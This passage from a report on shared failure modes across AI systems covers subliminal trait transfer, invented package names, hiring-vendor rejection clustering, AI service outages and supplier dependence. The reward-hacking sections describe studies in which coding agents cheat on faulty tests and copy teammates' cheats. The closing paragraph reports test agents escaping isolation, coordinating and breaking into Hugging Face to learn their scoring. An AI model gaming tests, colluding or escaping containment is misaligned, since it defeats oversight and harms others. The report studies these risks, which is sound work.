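| Different families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The rise is in the probability that the student names the animal. Switching model family stopped most of the transfer. Some weak transfer remained, since chance alone would rarely put more than about 4% of the students in the last row above every control.

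Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. Telling a model to love owls shifts its internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student trained to imitate those numbers learns to shift its own activity in the same direction. If the student has the same base model, that direction also represents owls in the student. Different model families represent concepts differently, so a student from another family doesn't learn to love owls from the same numbers. In one test, shifting a model along its own direction usually made its numbers easier for it to predict, but shifting OLMo made Qwen's numbers harder for OLMo to predict.

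This protection is weaker when the training data carries some of the trait's meaning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that traits hidden in a selection of ordinary preference data, which pairs better answers with worse ones, reached four unrelated models. Tang and colleagues also found transfer in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, some from the same family, when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. Those probabilities include the probability of the animal's name, even if the name never appears in the text. A developer who trains on the output of another company's model is therefore less likely to pick up quirks unrelated to the text's meaning than traits the meaning conveys.

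Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributed it to LoRA, a common, low-compute way to adapt a model by training a small add-on instead of all its weights. The paper also found that the effect largely vanished if the student's standing instructions changed between training and testing. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) showed that full training can transmit a trait too, but needs far more data. With 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with all its weights trained named cats 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student with the smallest LoRA add-on. The effect is real but depends heavily on how the developer trains the student. Dubiński and colleagues say they haven't established how much it matters in commercial training,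 where datasets are larger and more varied.

### Invented package names

Programmers build software from packages, ready-made pieces of code that they download by name from public registries. AI models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. If many models invent the same name, an attacker can predict that name and register a malicious package under it, which could reach users of all those models.

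*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five leading models on 199,840 programming requests and checked the package names against the live registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages the models mentioned did not exist. All five models invented 104 names in common, so switching between them would not have protected a user from those names. Independent guesses would hardly ever match by chance, but several models may well produce the same name if it sounds like a real package.

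*PackMonitor* (2026) cites an earlier study of 16 models in which 19.7% of recommended packages were invented, with 205,474 distinct names. The rate has since fallen, but the 2026 models still invent packages about as often as the commercial models of 2024 did. The main change is that open-weight models have caught up.

*WildCode Revisited* (2025) concluded, more reassuringly, that newer models mostly invent one-off names instead of converging on the same one. It tested five models, and all 21 JavaScript packages they invented appeared only once. But the models named only 325 JavaScript packages in total, and a sample that small would easily miss a rare name that several models share. Both findings can be true if most invented names are one-offs but many models share a small number of others.

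Unlike the planted flaws, this one arises by itself, and there is some evidence of its effects outside the laboratory. People registered about 1% of the invented names within six months, and accidentally publishing the list had no detectable effect on that rate. At least 23 of the names the models suggested had previously hosted malware, which the registries removed, and someone registered another with malware after the test. So attackers do use such names, but *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* does not report how many people installed such a package because a model recommended it.

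### Agents that copy cheating

Agents can also pick up a flaw from one another without further training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. In most conditions, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, with each entry marked as accepted or rejected. The 17 experiments covered 20,111 agents.

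In teams working over several rounds, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Part of that gap may arise because some problems tempt every agent to cheat. Vaid therefore also gave agents a planted record of teammates' work and varied only its contents. One accepted cheat in the record raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% in the main model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1.

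Catching cheats only partly solved the problem. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat still cheated. Agents can see from a rejection that the method is forbidden, but they can still learn how it works from the record.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see six neighbours' work, and planted one cheater in each network. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while the others cheated 2% of the time. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

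When Vaid showed other models an accepted cheat, every OpenAI model tested used it more often than when working alone, and so did two small open models from the Llama and Qwen families. Claude Opus 5.5 never used it and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

This looks like strong evidence for switching family, but a study from the month before found almost the reverse order. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained open-weight agents in a way that led them to cheat, then showed their code to 14 other models. These are some of the results when each model saw ten examples from an agent built on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B:

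| Model that saw the code | Share of its submissions that cheated |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% |
| Qwen3-235B | 41% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, without the cheating training | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% |

The cheating spread easily from Qwen to Claude and Gemini, while an untrained copy of the cheater's own model hardly picked it up. Common ancestry therefore matters much less here than it does for subliminal learning. A model has to understand the cheat and be willing to use it, so a weak model may avoid cheating only because it can't follow the example. The large difference between two versions of Claude also suggests that buyers should test the specific version for the kind of cheating their tasks allow, instead of relying on the brand.

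Mixing model families within a team may only lessen the problem. *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (2026) studied agents that pass a decision, such as which candidate to favour, along a chain, and found that bias grew as each agent built on the previous one's reasoning. Bias grew less in a mixed team than in a team made up entirely of the worse model, but more than in a team made up entirely of the better one.

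Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. In some teams without a planted cheat, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before there was any teammate's work to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Without that sentence, 6% of team agents with an empty record cheated. The rate of first cheats among agents in commercial use, which Vaid did not measure, may therefore depend on small details of how companies write their instructions.

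## Measurements of deployed systems: hiring, outages and dependence

Records from deployed systems partly show how often one person runs into the same mistake at several companies and how often the services people rely on go down. Laboratory tests can show that models share mistakes, but they can't measure these frequencies. The most detailed records come from hiring, where researchers could follow the same applicant across employers.

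### One vendor, 156 employers

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied applications screened by pymetrics, a company that sold hiring software. The data covers 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Pymetrics supplied the data but could not veto the research.

Applicants played 12 or 16 short online games that measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. The software was not a language model and didn't read CVs. For each position, pymetrics trained a classifier to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in that role from random people in its database. The classifier gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommended those who scored at least 0.5. On average, 41.8% of applications were not recommended. Bommasani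 and colleagues treat these as rejections because the average position drew 2,404 applications and recruiters were unlikely to look at the ones the software hadn't recommended, but the researchers couldn't see what the employers actually did.

Some employers shared a model. Pymetrics used 42 of its models at more than one company, and anyone who applied to two companies using the same model got the same score from both. Few applicants did this, and it was much more common for them to be scored by different models using the same game results. Twelve of the games were the same for every position, and pymetrics reused each person's results for 330 days. Someone who played badly once would therefore have those results used by every pymetrics client they applied to during that period. These shared results would have linked employers' decisions even if every employer had used its own model.

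### Rejection from every position

Among people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4% were recommended for none of them. Bommasani and colleagues compared this figure with an independence baseline. For each person, they multiplied together the rejection rates of the ten positions, which gives the chance that ten unrelated applicants, one per position, would all be rejected.

The observed rate of rejection from all ten positions was one applicant in 25. By a rough calculation, if each position rejected 41.8% of applicants independently, the rate would be about one in 6,000. If each rejected half, it would be about one in 1,000.

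However, the 4% figure for ten positions represents only about 21 people, because just 522 of the 3.4 million applicants applied to exactly ten. Many more people (35,712) applied to four positions, and 10% of them were rejected by all four, compared with 3% to 6% under the same two rough assumptions. The observed rate was above the study's own baseline at every number of applications.

People who send many applications also aren't typical. Someone who gets a job after the first or second application usually stops applying, so those who reach ten have probably done worse than average. This would raise the rate of total rejection even if the models had nothing in common.

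### Why ten applications become 25

Bommasani and colleagues avoided that problem with a simulation. The models always give the same answer to the same game results, so the researchers could test how people would have fared if they had applied elsewhere. They had pymetrics run 495 models on a random sample of applicants, and got results for 939. Every model rejected some people, but even the least successful applicant was recommended by 52 models, or about 11%, so nobody was rejected by all of them.

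That is less reassuring than it sounds, because nobody applies for 495 jobs. If the least successful applicant had picked ten of the models at random, the chance of being rejected by all ten would have been about one in three. With 25 models, it would have been about 6%.

In a more realistic version, the researchers limited each person to models that had assessed at least one of the same applicants as a model the person had really faced. This gave each person 145 models on average. The researchers then drew models at random from each person's set and calculated the share of people rejected by every model drawn. That share first fell below 0.1% at 25 models, compared with ten under the independence baseline.

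The baseline figure assumes that each model rejects half of applicants independently, so the chance that ten all reject the same person is 0.5¹⁰, or just under 0.1%. The higher figure arises because some people are much less likely than others to get a recommendation. Suppose 85% of models reject each person in an unlucky 5% of applicants, and 48% reject each of the others. The average rejection rate is still about 50%, but after ten applications about 1% of people have no recommendation, nearly all of them from the unlucky group. It takes 25 applications to bring that share below 0.1%. These proportions are invented, but the arithmetic is the same as in Eckhardt and Lee's model of software failures, with applicants in place of inputs.

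The figure of 25 is approximate, because 0.1% of 939 people is about one person. It is also only the number needed to get one recommendation from the software, and a recruiter could still reject a recommended applicant.

### Is the vendor to blame?

Competent employers will agree about some applicants even if they screen separately, so finding more agreement than statistically independent decisions would produce doesn't by itself show that sharing a vendor did harm.

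Bommasani and colleagues tried to answer this with data from an earlier experiment by Kline and colleagues, who had sent 83,000 applications from invented people to 108 large US companies. Those companies presumably used a mixture of human screening and software from different vendors. Bommasani and colleagues grouped applications with the same name and personal traits, treated each group as one applicant, and found that total rejection was about as common as independence predicts:

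| Applications sent | Invented applicants | Predicted to get no callback | Got no callback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,105 | 57.7% | 58.2% |
| 4 | 318 | 33.3% | 28.9% |
| 10 | 124 | 6.4% | 3.2% |
| 15 | 375 | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| 20 | 218 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

They suggest that the excess in the pymetrics data may be a distinctive feature of screening by a single provider. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because Kline and colleagues designed their invented applicants to be equally appealing, apart from traits such as race and age whose effect they wanted to measure. Employers therefore had little reason to agree on whom to reject, whatever software they used. Real applicants to pymetrics clients differed in many ways. A fairer test would compare how the same real applicants fare with employers that share one vendor and with employers that use different ones.

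The study also has no independent measure of how good the applicants were or how well the games predicted performance at work. The 21 people might have been unsuited to all ten jobs, or the games might have wrongly rated them unsuitable each time. The data shows that rejections from one vendor's models clustered on the same people, but not how many of those rejections were mistakes. Hedden and Raghavan dispute whether clustering is bad for applicants as a group.

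### Faults that an average conceals

The pymetrics data also shows that a shared vendor can look fair overall even when some of its individual products do not. US regulators may investigate if a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's rate and the gap is statistically significant. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% from White applicants, which is within that limit. But when Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately, 10.6% of those with enough data fell outside the limit for Black applicants and 5.3% for Asian applicants. About a quarter of all applications from Black applicants went to such positions.

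Most applicants didn't state their race, so the true number of affected positions may be higher. Pymetrics had tried to remove bias from each model, and its own researchers had found no problem in an earlier analysis that pooled all the applications. An employer that relies on a vendor's overall audit may therefore have a biased model without knowing it, so it has reason to ask for results for its own positions.

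This evidence comes from one vendor and a method that today's language models don't use. Software that reads CVs might make employers' decisions more or less alike. Kim and colleagues also found heavy overlap when language models ranked CVs for simulated firms, but nobody has published a record of real decisions made with a language model that is as large as the pymetrics one.

### Commercial models that fail the same people

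An earlier study by Toups and colleagues, described in Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023), examined the predictions of nine commercial models from several vendors. It covered three models each for text, images and speech, and 11 datasets with 1.7 million examples in all. In every group studied, the models were all right or all wrong on the same example more often than their separate error rates would predict.

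When one vendor improved its model, the gains went mostly to people whom the other models already served well. Speech systems can therefore become more accurate year after year and still all fail to recognise the same person's accent.

Toups and colleagues also compared three models with two dermatologists on 656 images of skin lesions. The models' results were more uniform than expected on darker skin and slightly less uniform than expected on lighter skin, while the dermatologists' results showed no such difference. Two dermatologists are too few to represent the profession, but the result shows that human judgement need not have the same pattern of shared errors as the models.

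The models were commercial products, but the examples came from test datasets. Toups said the team didn't know where companies used these systems or who the users were, so it couldn't estimate the effect on people's lives. The pymetrics study is a large advance in this respect because it studied real job applicants.

### What user reports measure

Outages are easier to notice than shared errors, and people complain about them in public. Ookla runs Downdetector, a website where users report that a service isn't working. According to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026), Ookla analysed 3.72 million reports from US users over 471 days, from January 2025 to mid-April 2026. The reports covered ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and two cloud services. Ookla counted a day as a severe disruption if a service received more than ten times its median daily reports for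 the whole period.

By this measure, the four AI services together had six severe days in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the last quarter of that year and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. A date on which two services had severe days counted twice. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Gemini for seven, Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two, so most of the increase came from Claude.

Part of Claude's increase may reflect growth in its number of users. Suppose one user in 10,000 reports a problem on an ordinary day. A service with 100,000 users then gets ten reports a day. If it stays that size for most of the period, its median is ten and any day with more than 100 reports is severe. Once it grows to 1.2 million users, it gets 120 reports on an ordinary day, so every day counts as severe even though the service is no less reliable.

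Claude's history partly fits this pattern. It had almost no reports until mid-July 2025, about 195 days into the period. Those quiet days lowered its median to the level of one of its calmer days after July, so later days were more likely to exceed ten times the median. But reports in March 2026 were nearly three times February's, and the number of users is unlikely to have tripled in a month. So reliability probably declined too, though the size of the decline can't be determined from the reports.

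ChatGPT shows the opposite effect. It has so many users that its median is high, so only a very large outage produces a severe day. It had four of the five days with the most reports for any AI service in the data, including about 68,000 reports on 2 December 2025.

User reports are therefore useful for finding out when something went wrong, but not for comparing services. On 3 September 2026, for example, when several AI services had trouble, ChatGPT peaked at more than 35,000 US reports and Claude at about 1,400, although Claude's main incident lasted almost an hour longer. Google announced no Gemini outage, but Gemini still drew about 500 reports. Some of those users may have had a real problem, and others may have blamed the wrong service.

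### Availability figures from the providers

Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* lists the following figures, taken from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own status pages in early September 2026. An API lets other companies' software use a model, and Codex and Claude Code are programming tools.

| Service | Reported availability over 90 days | Equivalent time lost |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 99.64% | 7.8 hours |
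| OpenAI's API | 99.94% | 1.3 hours |
| Codex | 100% | None |
| Claude's website | 99.40% | 13.0 hours |
| Anthropic's API | 99.50% | 10.8 hours |
| Claude Code | 99.44% | 12.1 hours |

A business that builds on a model usually depends on the API, so the API row is more relevant to it than the chatbot row. For OpenAI, the two rows differ by a factor of six.

These percentages are also less exact than they look. *Issues accessing ChatGPT for logged-out users* (2026) cautions that OpenAI's figures combine all subscription tiers, models and types of error, and that individual customers' experience may differ. If one model fails completely while the others work, the combined figure will barely change, but a hospital that relies on that model will have no service. Codex's perfect score is odd, because OpenAI had logged an incident affecting four parts of Codex the day before Notebookcheck checked.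 Customers who need a precise figure can record their own failed requests, including those that return an error or take too long to be useful. Neither these records nor the published percentages cover wrong answers.

### Do rival services fail together?

For a buyer considering a second provider, how much the providers' outages overlap matters more than how long each outage lasts. If two providers are each down 0.5% of the time and fail independently, both will be down at once for about 13 minutes a year. If 10% of their failures have a shared cause, that rises to about four and a half hours. Each provider's availability figure is the same in both cases.

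On 3 September, OpenAI logged its incident from 14:58 to 16:55 UTC and Anthropic logged its main one from 13:26 to 16:16, an overlap of 78 minutes. If failures were independent, the availability figures for ChatGPT and Claude's website suggest they would overlap for roughly 0.36% × 0.6% of the time, or about three minutes every 90 days. At that rate, 78 minutes of overlap would take about seven years to accumulate.

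This looks like good evidence of a shared cause if failure is measured by official downtime, but not if it is measured by the length of logged incidents. An incident may affect only some users, so it can last two hours while adding much less to the official downtime. OpenAI logged 55 incidents in July and August. If they lasted an hour on average, OpenAI had an incident in progress 3.7% of the time. If Anthropic had a similar record, incidents at the two companies would overlap by chance for almost three hours every 90 days, so an overlap of 78 minutes would be unremarkable.

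Days when several services fail at once attract more attention than days when only one fails, so starting from a day that made the news for this reason is also misleading. Even the list of services that failed in one such case is uncertain. OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026) includes Gemini, but Notebookcheck found no official outage notice for it. Some news coverage blamed one of Microsoft's data-centre regions, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic named a cause, and Microsoft's incident history had no entry for that region that day.

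Ookla's totals can't answer the question either. Claude had severe days on 43% of dates in early 2026, so about three of Gemini's seven severe days would coincide with Claude's by chance alone.

A proper test of whether services fail independently would send identical requests to each one every minute for a year or more, then compare the overlap in failures with the overlap expected by chance for that hour and day of the week. It would need to adjust for time because services that share no equipment may still all fail more often when American offices are busy. It would also need to check which service failed first, because customers leaving a failed service can overload its rival, and that overlap comes from a cascade rather than a common cause. No such test seems to have been published, so a buyer has little basis for assuming either that failures are independent or that any particular fraction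 of them has a common cause.

### How many firms rely on the same suppliers

Surveys of financial firms give the best counts of dependence, mainly because regulators ask for them. In the Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 118 firms listed their three main outside providers of cloud services, models and data. The three most common model providers made up 44% of all those named, up from 18% in 2022. The top three cloud providers made up 73%, somewhat less than in 2022.

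These are shares of mentions, which can understate dependence. Suppose 100 firms all rely on one model provider, and each also names two small providers that no other firm uses. The top three providers then account for only 102 of the 300 mentions, or 34%, even though a failure at the shared provider would affect every firm.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* found that 76% of the financial firms it surveyed used OpenAI's models, 57% used Google's, 35% used Anthropic's and 15% used DeepSeek's. The top three cloud providers served more than 80% of firms. Regulators share some of this exposure, since 48% of those surveyed used OpenAI.

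Because 76% and 57% add up to 133%, at least 33% of the firms must use both OpenAI and Google, though this doesn't mean either could take over the other's work.

The British regulators repeated their survey in July 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded and that 39% of their AI systems came from third parties, up from 33% in 2024. Among systems the firms considered highly material, meaning those with the greatest effect on the business, the third-party share rose from 35% to 53%. The top three providers accounted for 79% of cloud and computing relationships.

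The regulators warned against comparing years directly, because the respondents and the scope of the survey had changed. Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026) notes that participation was also voluntary. Firms with more interest in AI may therefore have been more likely to reply. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) says that the ten firms with the most AI systems reported 43% of the total. A percentage of systems therefore largely reflects a few big institutions, and smaller firms may depend on suppliers more or less than it suggests.

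Firms expect the problem to grow, though the evidence here consists of judgements about risk rather than measurements of it. Wraight reports that 40% of firms rated dependence on critical third parties as a high or severe concern, and 63% expected to do so within one to three years. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) similarly warned in November that AI was deepening connections across the financial system "through common technologies and providers".

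The headline results of these surveys do not include how many firms have tested a substitute, which is the number most relevant to a single point of failure. A firm can have contracts with three model providers and still have prompts, safety checks and staff training that work with only one. A regulator could find out how many firms have a working backup by asking each one when it last ran an important process for a full day without its main provider, and how much slower or less accurate the work was.

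### Suppliers' suppliers

Firms can only report the dependence they know about. Suppose ten banks buy fraud detection from ten vendors who all use the same AI model. A survey of the banks would record ten suppliers with a tenth of the market each, even though one fault in the model could affect every bank. In 2024, respondents to the British survey listed such embedded or "hidden" models among the risks they expected to increase most.

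Asking banks harder questions may not help much, because only 24% of respondents to the 2026 survey reported deep knowledge of their third-party AI systems, compared with 77% for systems they had built themselves. 81% relied on vendors' assurances and contracts, and a third said limited transparency was a major constraint on using outside AI.

Many employers can also share the same vendor. Bommasani and colleagues cite 2023 figures that more than 60% of the 100 largest US companies, and eight of the ten largest federal agencies, used HireVue, another hiring software company. A survey of which AI developers these employers use might miss HireVue, and a survey of their hiring vendors would miss whatever HireVue depends on.

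Hidden dependence doesn't always add risk, because a vendor may switch to a second model when the first fails, giving its customers a backup they don't know they have. To find out what banks depend on through their vendors, a regulator would have to ask each vendor which models, gateways and clouds it uses, and combine the answers with the banks' own lists. It would need to repeat this often, because a vendor can change models without its customers noticing.

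An outage sometimes reveals that one service depends on another. On 28 August 2026, Anthropic attributed trouble with two of its products to "an upstream cloud provider". A customer with a second AI service as a backup would need to know which provider that was and whether the backup also used it.

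## Case reports: what happened when shared systems failed

After a large failure, the company responsible often publishes a post-mortem explaining what went wrong. A good one shows how one fault reached thousands of users, which availability percentages and surveys of dependence can't show. The best-documented case involved security software, not an AI model.

### One file on 8.5 million computers

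CrowdStrike's Falcon program runs deep inside a computer's operating system to detect attacks. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent Windows machines a new data file describing suspicious behaviour. According to CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, the file required Falcon to check 21 values, but Falcon had only 20. Earlier files had accepted anything as the 21st value, so nobody had noticed the mismatch. This time Falcon tried to read a value that didn't exist, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike had also designed its automated check for 21 values, so the file had passed.

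CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines had crashed by then. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of those that crashed belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

Recovery took much longer than withdrawing the update, because a computer that crashes whenever it starts can't download a correction. Staff had to start each machine in a special mode and delete the file, and encrypted machines also needed a recovery key. About 99% of the Windows machines running Falcon were back online by 29 July, ten days after the update. Thousands of computers at a single company had to wait for a few technicians, as in Chen and colleagues' repair queue but on a much larger scale.

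The failure didn't affect Macs, Linux machines, or machines that were switched off during the 78 minutes. Some customers had stayed a version or two behind on Falcon so that other people would find the bugs first. This didn't protect them, because the delay applied to the program and not to its data files. Customers of a hosted AI model can be in a similar position, since they may be able to stay on one version of the model while the provider changes the filters and routing around it.

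### Faults beneath the services

On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon made its DynamoDB database impossible to find. Many of Amazon's other cloud services use DynamoDB, and they locate it through DNS, the internet's address book. According to Amazon's post-mortem, two copies of a program kept the address up to date. One copy ran very slowly and replaced a newer list of addresses with an old one. The other then deleted the old list because it was out of date, which left no address.

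Engineers restored the address in less than three hours, but full recovery took more than 14. The system that manages Amazon's rented servers had lost contact with many of them, and its backlog was so large that it made no progress until engineers reduced its workload. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026) cites more than 315,000 US problem reports and describes how such cloud faults spread to AI services. The AI search service Perplexity was among those that went down. The fault was confined to Amazon's region in northern Virginia, so customers elsewhere could keep working unless part of their system relied on Virginia.

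Nine days later, Microsoft's cloud also had an outage. CRN's *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage* says it affected at least one airline, an airport and a large telecommunications company, though it seemed less disruptive than Amazon's. A company that had moved everything from Amazon to Microsoft in those nine days would have had both outages, while one that could run on either cloud could have avoided them.

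On 18 November 2025, a failure at Cloudflare made both ChatGPT and Claude unreachable for many users, although neither service's models had failed. People who kept one as a backup for the other could lose both. Cloudflare acts as a proxy for websites, and its software judges whether a visitor is a person or a bot by checking for characteristics listed in a file. Cloudflare regenerates this file every few minutes. It explained in its post-mortem that a change to database permissions had filled the file with duplicate entries. The file then exceeded a fixed size limit, and the software that handles web traffic crashed.

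For a while, good and bad versions of the file alternated, so the network kept recovering and failing. Cloudflare's engineers first suspected an attack. They restored most traffic after about three hours and everything after nearly six by replacing the bad file with an older one. For customers on Cloudflare's older traffic software, the same fault didn't cause errors but scored every visitor as a bot, so websites that blocked bots turned real people away.

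A confirmed fault at one of OpenAI's own suppliers also interrupted ChatGPT on 23 July 2026. OpenAI (2026) attributed the problem to failed network maintenance at an infrastructure provider, which disrupted traffic into and out of one region. Service recovered after about three and a half hours, but the provider's automatic defences against traffic floods then disrupted it again, perhaps because returning users looked like an attack. The incident lasted six hours and 42 minutes. OpenAI didn't name the provider in its summary, so a customer looking for a backup would not have known which provider to avoid.

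### Claude, Grok and ChatGPT on 3 September 2026

The overlap on 3 September says little by itself about a common cause, but the order of events and the companies' explanations say more:

| Service | Problems began (UTC) | Problems ended (UTC) | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:26 | 16:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | About 13:30 | About 17:00 | An outage at a computing centre in Memphis |
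| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43 | 15:17, then more errors until 16:55 | A routing error, for the first period |

The evidence that Claude's and Grok's problems were linked is fairly strong. They began within minutes of each other, and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, also rents computing power to other companies, including Anthropic. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reports that the company apologised to unnamed partners affected by the Memphis outage. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* says Anthropic agreed in May to use all the capacity of that Memphis data centre, whose chips SpaceXAI owns.

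That agreement also complicates the explanation, because if Anthropic was using all of Colossus 1, Grok was presumably running somewhere else, and one fault would have had to reach both places. A power or network failure might do that, but SpaceXAI didn't disclose what had gone wrong. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's incident log, shows that Anthropic had identified the cause by 13:41 and that most of the affected models had recovered by 15:25. Grok was still down then, but that doesn't rule out a shared fault, because Anthropic might have moved its work to other data centres.

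The case for including ChatGPT is much weaker. Its problems began 77 minutes after Claude's, and OpenAI gave a different cause, a routing error. The AI Downside's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Went Down at the Same Time* (2026) raises the possibility of a cascade, in which each outage sent users to the next service. But OpenAI fixed the routing error in 34 minutes, while Claude and Grok were still failing, so the extra demand would still have been there when ChatGPT recovered. Overload is a more likely cause of the second period of errors.

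Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reported that public information had not confirmed a common cause for the Claude, Grok and ChatGPT outages. Most likely, Claude and Grok shared a cause and ChatGPT had a separate fault. Anthropic or SpaceXAI could largely settle the question by disclosing whether the Memphis outage cut off Claude's servers.

Customers' choice of backup mattered a great deal that morning. Someone who used Claude's Opus 5 model and kept Grok in reserve could rely on neither for about two and three-quarter hours. With ChatGPT in reserve, the same person would have had one reliable service for the first 77 minutes, then none for at least 34 minutes. Duke OIT's *AI* (2026) records trouble with both Claude and OpenAI's models at a university that offered both to its staff and students.

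Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, concluded that switching models does little when several services fail together. But Claude's smaller Sonnet model kept working while the larger Opus returned errors, so a company whose software could fall back to Sonnet might have avoided most of the disruption without a second supplier.

### The Microsoft outage of November 2026

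On 12 November 2026, Microsoft's email service failed in much of the world. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traced the failure to a Windows defect on its gateway servers, which pass traffic to and from the email system. A July update had introduced the defect, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026), but it did no visible harm for about four months.

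Three ordinary events then coincided. Planned maintenance had cut the gateways' capacity by 14%, Microsoft had moved traffic from its Teams meeting software onto them, and the North American working day was at its busiest. Microsoft says its servers would normally have coped, but the defect caused some to stop responding. The system automatically sent their traffic to other gateways with the same defect, and those stopped too. More than 80% of the affected gateways failed, and losing four in five servers leaves each of the others with five times its usual traffic.

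This was both a common-mode failure, because the servers shared a defect, and a cascading one, because each server that stopped added to the load on the rest. Spare gateways with the same software would have delayed the collapse but might not have prevented it. *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (Endicott, 2026) reports that a system meant to contain such failures also failed. Laboratory tests were also a poor guide because the newer servers in use were more vulnerable than those in the test labs, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*.

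The outage reached 74 countries, according to *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026). It also stopped Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, although nothing was wrong with the AI model. Administrators couldn't open the tools they used to manage their organisations' devices, according to news reports collected in *Microsoft Outage* (Tsai, 2026). An outage plan is much less useful if its instructions, contact list and control panel are all on the system that has failed.

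*How the Microsoft outage impacted courts and governments* (Lotz, 2026) reports that during the outage, courts in Maine warned that they might not have received emailed requests for protection orders, which are meant to keep people safe from an abuser. British police forces asked people to phone instead of using online forms. According to Lotz, Microsoft announced "encouraging recovery progress" about 22 hours after it began investigating the problem. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) put the total at almost 24 hours. Microsoft did not lose stored email, and a consultant told Lotz that courts typically have manual procedures. The damage would have been worse if email had been lost or courts had no such procedures.

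Within days, Chase customers had trouble with banking, United Airlines delayed flights, and the US aviation regulator stopped departures nationwide. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, found no evidence of a single cause, such as AI-assisted hacking, though many people suspected one. Chase blamed a bug in its own software, while the regulator said a flood of network traffic had destabilised old equipment. These failures had less in common than Claude's and Grok's, but customers experienced them as one crisis.

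Walker's experts suggested that AI played an indirect part. They said institutions are rushing to update old software because AI models can now find and exploit security flaws very quickly, and hurried updates cause outages. If they are right, delaying an update to a shared platform leaves every user open to attack, but a careless update can cut off service to all of them. Other experts doubted that AI played any part, and none of the companies named it as a cause in their explanations.

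### Break-ins through shared tools

The attack on LiteLLM, the free gateway library, began in another shared tool. In March 2026, attackers compromised Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers ran automatically when preparing new releases. The developers believe the attackers used Trivy to steal the credentials needed to publish LiteLLM. On 24 March, the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to the main public registry for Python software.

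The malicious code searched each machine for passwords and access keys. A gateway is an unusually good place to find them, because it needs the keys to all the AI services a company uses. A firm that used five model providers could still lose all five keys through one installation. The provider that issued a stolen key had no fault to fix, and might see only a customer making unusual requests.

The registry blocked the two versions within hours, but companies that had installed one still had to find and replace every key the code might have reached. Those that had set their software to use a specific earlier version of LiteLLM were safe, including users of its official ready-made server package. Luck also helped, because a bug in the malicious code made an engineer's computer run out of memory, and the engineer investigated. Better-written malware might have stayed in place for much longer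 and reached more than the 2,500 organisations the OECD counted.

In July 2026, some AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, the site where developers share open-weight models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and found that about 1,200 agents were communicating through a message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test would score them.

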